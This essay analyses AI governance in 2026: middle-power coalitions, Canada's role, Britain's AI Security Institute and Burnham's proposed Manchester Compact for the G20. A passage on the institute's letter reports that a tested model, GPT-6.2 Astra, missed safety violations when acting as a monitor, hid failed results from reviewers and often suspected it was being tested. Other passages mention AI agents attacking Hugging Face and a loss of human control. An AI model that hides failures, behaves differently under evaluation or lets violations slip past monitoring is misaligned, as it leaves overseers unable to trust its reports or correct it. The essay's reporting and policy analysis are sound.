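Greater independence would not directly restrain anyone at the frontier of AI, and a larger market might even speed up the race. The best safety argument for pooling is indirect. A government that can survive losing access to an American model is freer to criticise the company that made it, and a group of large public buyers can require outside testing in its contracts. The RUSI plan includes common standards and joint evaluation, but a buyers' club that negotiated only on price and supply would do little for safety.

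### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any of these groups can make rapid progress in normal times. They argue that the United States sees no reason to restrain its companies through a treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential models. International institutions lack the power and staff to enforce rules, and governments disagree about the basic facts. A serious AI crisis could break this deadlock, because leaders would have to decide quickly, opponents would find it harder to object, and everyone would see the harm of doing nothing.

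The authors point to Chernobyl and to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to tougher international standards for banks. They do not want a crisis or expect one to produce good rules by itself. Their case studies suggest that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, such as the committee that wrote the new banking standards, which had existed since 1974. They therefore want governments to draft treaties with agreed red lines now, give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, prepare ways to shut models down, and set up private channels between officials and experts.

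Wilkinson and colleagues' premise that fear will push governments together is doubtful. Since their paper appeared in March 2026, governments have had two serious shocks, Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, but Washington also shut allies out of American models in June and temporarily kept new ones from British testers in September. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that neither shock was large enough to count as the crisis they describe. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since any failure to cooperate can be explained by saying the disaster was too small. A disaster large enough to test it, such as a permanent loss of control, might leave nobody able to negotiate.

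It is still worth middle powers preparing, because a draft treaty or an emergency contact list would also be useful if governments decided to cooperate before a disaster. Middle powers can write both without permission from the United States or China.

### Could Canada lead?

Two days after the American export controls began, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed the disruption on overreliance on certain models. "It is never a good idea to have one option", he said, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). At Davos earlier in the year, he had called on middle powers to work together. Fortune (2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to partner with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

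That week, policy advisers and campaigners met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Reporters could repeat remarks but not identify most speakers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some participants thought Canada could lead a group of countries that would set limits on AI companies independently of the United States and China. Canada has Yoshua Bengio, who leads the report, and strong research institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. It is also spending about £1.1 billion on its own computing power, according to RUSI.

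One speaker who had recently visited California said that people working at the leading laboratories were worried about the pace of development, did not trust the American government to act in good faith, and wanted middle powers to step in. This account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, but if it is accurate, a coalition of middle powers would have allies inside the companies it hoped to influence. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* also argues that middle powers should build safety frameworks with Silicon Valley.

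Another adviser in Ottawa said more bluntly that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in the development of AI capabilities, because Canada did not have "the right chips" to make such a demand. The adviser meant this as a reason to build a coalition rather than give up. The remark is right about Canada acting alone, because a pause would require American and Chinese companies to stop, and Canada can neither order them to stop nor punish them for refusing.

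Carney may not want to lead a counterweight to Washington in any case. According to BetaKit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI risks at the G7 summit that same week, and Carney agreed that the United States could lead one. Canada could still do more modest work. It belongs to the international network of AI institutes, which has no Chinese member, and it could propose inviting Chinese scientists to a meeting on testing methods. Canada would need the consent of its partners, including the United States, but it would not need computer chips or bargaining power.

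## Has Britain shaped outcomes, and could its G20 presidency?

Britain, like Canada, has neither the chips nor the market to force an AI developer to stop. It has tried to lead since 2023, and other countries have copied its testing institute and taken over hosting the summits it started. But no government has accepted a limit on AI development at Britain's request, and companies have accepted only limits they set for themselves. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, hopes to do better through the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union that Britain will chair in 2027.

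### What became of Britain's 2023 proposals

The last column of the table is guesswork, since nobody can rerun 2023 without Britain.

| British proposal | Who took it up | Position in December 2026 | Likely result without Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute to test frontier models | The United States within a week; later Canada, Japan, South Korea and others | Still running, though the American one has taken on other tasks | American testing anyway; fewer institutes elsewhere |
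| An international scientific report | More than 30 countries and organisations | Annual, but without American endorsement | A UN report, two years later |
| A joint statement on catastrophic risk | 27 other countries and the EU | No summit text since then that names a severe risk has both American and Chinese support | The G7's code, without China |
| Regular summits | South Korea, France, India, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates | Continuing, with little on severe risks | Separate national conferences |
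| Published company safety policies | 12 of 20 signatories by December 2025 | A legal duty in California and the EU | Some policies, since Anthropic already had one |
| Early access to models for British testers | The leading American developers | Continuing, but Washington interrupted it for 17 days | Probably no British access |
| Joint checks by several countries before a release | Nobody | Not in existence | The same |

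The scientific report is the clearest British success. Ministers proposed it and asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and the government's science department supported its operations, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The UN would probably have set up a scientific panel anyway, because it had created its advisory body on AI a few days before the Bletchley summit. But the UN panel's first report came out in July 2026, more than two years after Bengio's interim report of May 2024, and focuses less on severe risks.

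Britain has a weaker claim to have influenced the creation of the American institute. Biden's executive order had already required the US standards agency to write guidance on testing frontier models, so the US government would have done this work whatever Britain did. Britain's example probably mattered more to countries such as Germany, which decided two months after AISI tested Mythos to found an institute.

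The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, saw wider effects. It observed that concern about catastrophic risks had grown in China since Bletchley, that Chinese leaders often praised the summit, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. The timing is weak evidence that Bletchley was the cause, since Xi's initiative had called for human control of AI before the summit.

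Britain has had much less effect on what governments and laboratories do. AISI finds weaknesses that companies then fix, and the deadline set at Seoul encouraged more companies to publish safety frameworks. Both may have made companies more careful about how they release models, but neither has stopped a company from building one.

Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes Britain as gaining influence through its growing community of AI safety organisations. These organisations do shape what is known about AI safety, and their expertise can persuade people who are willing to listen. But in September 2026, AISI's expertise did not stop the White House from asking two companies to withhold new models from AISI.

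### How British aims changed

Rishi Sunak wanted governments to agree that frontier AI was dangerous, and wanted Britain to host the discussion. Keir Starmer, who replaced him in July 2024, came to office promising binding rules for the biggest developers but soon put economic growth first. In January 2025 he adopted a plan to build data centres and spread AI through public services. A month later his government declined to sign the Paris statement and changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name.

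Opinio Juris calls this a sharp turn. Diplomacy changed more than AISI's testing, which changed little. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, traces the difficulty to the government's competing aims of using AI to gain growth and better public services while reducing its risks.

Burnham has moved faster than either of his predecessors. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that he admitted he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. According to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), he told reporters in September that he did not want to be a "doom-monger". Ten weeks later he warned of a "dangerous tipping point". When he remarked that the issue had grown "unbelievably" in importance since July, colleagues who knew more about technology responded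 with scorn in their WhatsApp groups.

Foreign governments have dealt with three British policies in three years and may reasonably wonder how long this one will last, though a prime minister who changes his mind when the evidence changes deserves some credit.

### Dependence on American companies

The entrepreneur Matt Clifford told TIME in 2024 that governments have long had protocols for talking to one another, but that until 2023 Britain had none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. Clifford knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally and helped design the taskforce that became AISI. He later wrote Starmer's growth plan. In 2026, while still chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, he took a role at Anthropic that the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) describes as global lobbying.

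That document is a letter to the AI minister from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. She called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts were too serious for Clifford to manage by stepping out of particular decisions. ARIA does not test models, so the case is not evidence that Anthropic influences AISI. But it illustrates how few people Britain's access to the laboratories has depended on, and how easily those people can take roles at them.

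Britain's agreements with AI companies combine safety with commerce. A memorandum that Starmer's government signed with OpenAI in July 2025 covered sharing technical information with AISI, investment in infrastructure and the use of OpenAI's products in public services. Ministers signed similar agreements with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of these is legally binding. A minister who wanted to be tough on one of the companies would have to consider the possible effects on AISI's access, a planned data centre and the software in government offices.

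Washington can apply the same kind of pressure. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain. By December, American officials had suspended the deal, according to press reports, because they wanted concessions on unrelated matters such as food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. A British AI law that annoyed American companies could easily become another such dispute.

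*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while proceeding carefully as calls for regulation grow. But American companies could take away Britain's best diplomatic asset more easily than any other.

Britain has somewhat more influence than its ministers suggest. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is American, but DeepMind's headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, where Parliament can make law. The business secretary overlooks the company when arguing that frontier development happens abroad. Alphabet could move the work out of Britain if the rules became too strict, but moving a large laboratory is expensive, and avoiding a duty to report incidents would hardly justify the expense.

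### The AI Security Institute's letter

Burnham's warning in November drew on a four-page letter dated 29 November from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They thought AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were "highly uncertain". Burnham had the letter published the next day.

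The directors' argument begins with the amount of AI research that AI now does. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German account of the letter, adds that the average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six working days of AI labour for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. The evaluator METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as a result. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that the prospect of AI that improves itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months".

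Faster progress leaves less time to examine each model, and there is far more to examine. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. No human team can read everything they do, so other AI systems have to monitor some of it.

AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that this kind of watching is unreliable. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, possibly because the chain of thought contained excuses that Astra accepted. If two reviewers each missed 19% of violations independently, both would miss only about 4%. But two copies of the same model would probably overlook many of the same things, so adding reviewers might help much less.

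Astra also hid failed results from reviewers. In 85% of runs it suspected that it was being tested, so those runs show only how it behaves under that suspicion. De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

The weakest part of the letter's forecast is the assumption that control will lag behind, since AI that speeds up the development of new models could also speed up research on controlling them. The monitoring figures are the best evidence against this objection, because people would also have to check the automated safety research, and they might have to rely on reviewers like Astra to do it.

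The letter came from a body with no legal powers, but it had a strong effect on the British government. Burnham based his evidence to a parliamentary committee on it the next day. He had announced the G20 plan in September, before the letter, but the letter gave him a reason to hurry. By then he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of their research.

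### The Manchester Compact

On the eve of the UN General Assembly in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its relations with the EU, the United States and China, and AISI's expertise. In his speech on 22 September he also mentioned India, Brazil, the Commonwealth and Britain's seat on the Security Council, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and to work towards common global principles and standards. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes him as saying that these should give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare.

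In the same speech he called Britain America's closest ally. That is probably true, and it may help him in Washington, but Beijing is unlikely to see its rival's closest ally as neutral.

On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and set out its core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails but does not specify what a government that signed would have to do, so the third column below is an inference.

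| Guardrail | What it promises | What a state would probably have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Make developers show that they can detect and stop a misbehaving system | Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will do as intended |
| Transparency | Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Require disclosure and pass warnings to other governments | Countries define an incident differently, and many require no report |
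| Independent verification | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Secure access for outside testers | Companies protect their secrets, and governments want first access |
| Shared benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Widen access to useful AI while restricting dangerous abilities | Developers cannot recall open-weight models |

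The guardrail on control matters most, but its wording leaves open a hard choice about how strict it should be. If AISI's directors are right, no developer can promise that a frontier model will consistently do what people want. A government that took the guardrail literally would then have to stop the development of stronger models until researchers solved the problem. If "control" meant only that someone can notice trouble and switch the system off, many companies would claim to comply already. British negotiators will have to choose one of these readings or settle on something in between, such as banning AI from running a whole research project unless a person can interrupt it.

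Burnham's announcement contains no such ban. It describes self-improving AI as the main danger but proposes no limit on using AI to do AI research. It also sets no compute threshold or penalties and creates no new international body. The independent experts would check developers, but nobody would check whether governments were keeping their word. That is a serious gap if the United States and China are in a trust dilemma.

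Britain has something to offer in return for signatures. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, many of which have few people who can evaluate a frontier model. But AISI can share only its methods, software and staff time, not its access to closed models.

#### The timetable

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Britain then takes over the presidency. The Geneva AI summit in June 2027 would be a natural place to present a draft. Burnham will host the G20 leaders in Manchester in November 2027.

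Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long. At Anthropic, the share of research led by AI went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and the Manchester summit is almost a year away. If diplomats draft a text around what today's models can do, it could be out of date before anyone signs it. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, also expects the timetable to move, because so much changed in Burnham's first four months in office.

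One way around the problem is to agree on the easiest parts early. According to Enikos, Britain's first task in the G20 will be to build consensus on technical standards for advanced AI. Officials could agree on a common form for incident reports by the summer and leave the argument about self-improving AI to the leaders.

### Could the G20 agree?

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House article, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 at least includes both, along with the EU and the home countries of almost all frontier developers.

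The G20 presidency also gives Britain less control over who takes part than a convenor usually has. Sunak chose the guests at Bletchley and could exclude some of them from the second day. Burnham inherits a fixed membership that includes Russia, and because the G20 works by consensus, a government with no frontier AI and a grudge against Britain could hold up the text.

In November 2025, G20 members adopted a declaration at their Johannesburg summit even though the United States objected and boycotted the meeting. An AI safety agreement made without the United States would be a poor result, because it would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain.

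#### The United States

Before Burnham announced anything, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, explains that this matters, even though the G20 cannot compel anyone, because national regulators cite its language when they act at home. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

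The compact creates no institution, so it does not directly conflict with that American position. But Trump has also called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX", according to Stanciuc, and he spoke out against regulation again in Shenzhen in November. Burnham planned to reassure him in September that Britain would take a measured approach.

The American position is less settled than it sounds. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes the Commerce Department and the White House technology office as competing for control of AI policy. In September officials were still debating a regulator modelled on FINRA, an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed the idea.

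Burnham's best hope may be to take the compact's terms on control and verification from the accord that Trump signed with six companies in September. The White House could then present the compact as an American idea that other countries had adopted. But the text would be weaker, since the accord is not legally binding.

#### China and the EU

China should have no trouble with the core principle, which Xi has endorsed repeatedly since 2023, but the details will be harder. China wants the UN to be the main forum, and has its own organisation in Shanghai to promote. It also presents open-weight models as a gift to developing countries, which is hard to reconcile with keeping AI from bad actors. Independent checks on Chinese laboratories would be even harder for China to accept, unless it could choose the experts.

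The EU would find the compact easiest to sign, because its AI Act already covers many of the same issues and its technology commissioner had recently backed the G20 as a way to reach global rules. European negotiators might find the text too weak, and worry that companies would cite it as a substitute for the Act.

#### Gordon Brown's precedent

According to Enikos, Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, achieved during the financial crisis. At the London summit of April 2009, leaders agreed to treble the lending resources of the International Monetary Fund and turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board. The board coordinates standards that national regulators put into effect, and its members review one another's progress, but it cannot make law.

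That would be a good model for AI, but Brown had advantages that Burnham lacks. The banks had already failed, every member was losing money, and the United States wanted a coordinated response. Brown could also build on an existing organisation. Washington now opposes new bodies, and the harm from AI has so far been much smaller. Wilkinson and colleagues, including Krasodomski, argued in March that rapid agreement on AI might need a crisis first.

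The Financial Stability Board could collect reports of AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks without any government having to set up anything new. Its chair told G20 finance ministers around the start of September that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to Stan. The reports would cover only one kind of harm, but all the members have banks to protect.

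#### Coalitions outside the G20

Britain also has competition. Teknisk Ukeblad reported that Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control over AI on 21 September, the day before Burnham's speech, and that more than 20 countries had joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) urges Britain to help middle powers work together.

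This need not conflict with Krasodomski's advice to bring in Washington and Beijing. Britain could agree on a draft with Norway's group first and then take it to the full G20. If the great powers refused, the smaller group would still have common standards for testing and reporting. Its members could use these standards in public contracts, but could not make an American laboratory slow down.

The most likely outcome is a watered-down compact in which all members endorse human control without having to change any laws. It would still be a modest advance on the New Delhi declaration if it listed loss of control as a danger. An agreed definition of a serious AI incident would be more useful, and is realistic. The United States and China already need one for the channel they announced in September, and the other members need to know who will warn them of an incident.

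### Should Britain legislate first?

Burnham told the UN that fundamental decisions about AI were too important to leave to chance. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that he also thinks governments, not technology companies, should make them. In Britain, however, companies still decide whether to give AISI a model.

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that Labour should now keep its 2024 promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. Labour based that promise largely on guesses about future systems, because the best AI at the time could barely search the web by itself. Ritchie thinks the systems that would justify such rules now exist, and that a law would be sensible and popular.

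Onwurah raised the same issue from Parliament in a September letter to the AI minister. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still enough.

The government's objections have some merit when applied to a demanding British licensing system, and it makes sense to avoid writing detailed rules in January that an international agreement might contradict in November.

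But the critics have the better argument on incident reports and outside testing. Burnham is asking 20 other members to accept both, and they can fairly ask why Britain has not. A short law could require developers that operate or sell in Britain to report serious incidents and give AISI access to their strongest models. It would not help AISI if Washington forbade an American company to cooperate, but it would give other governments a working example of two of the four guardrails. It would also give AISI a legal right to information from Google DeepMind in London. Without it, Britain could sign its own compact and still depend on the company's goodwill to fulfil it.
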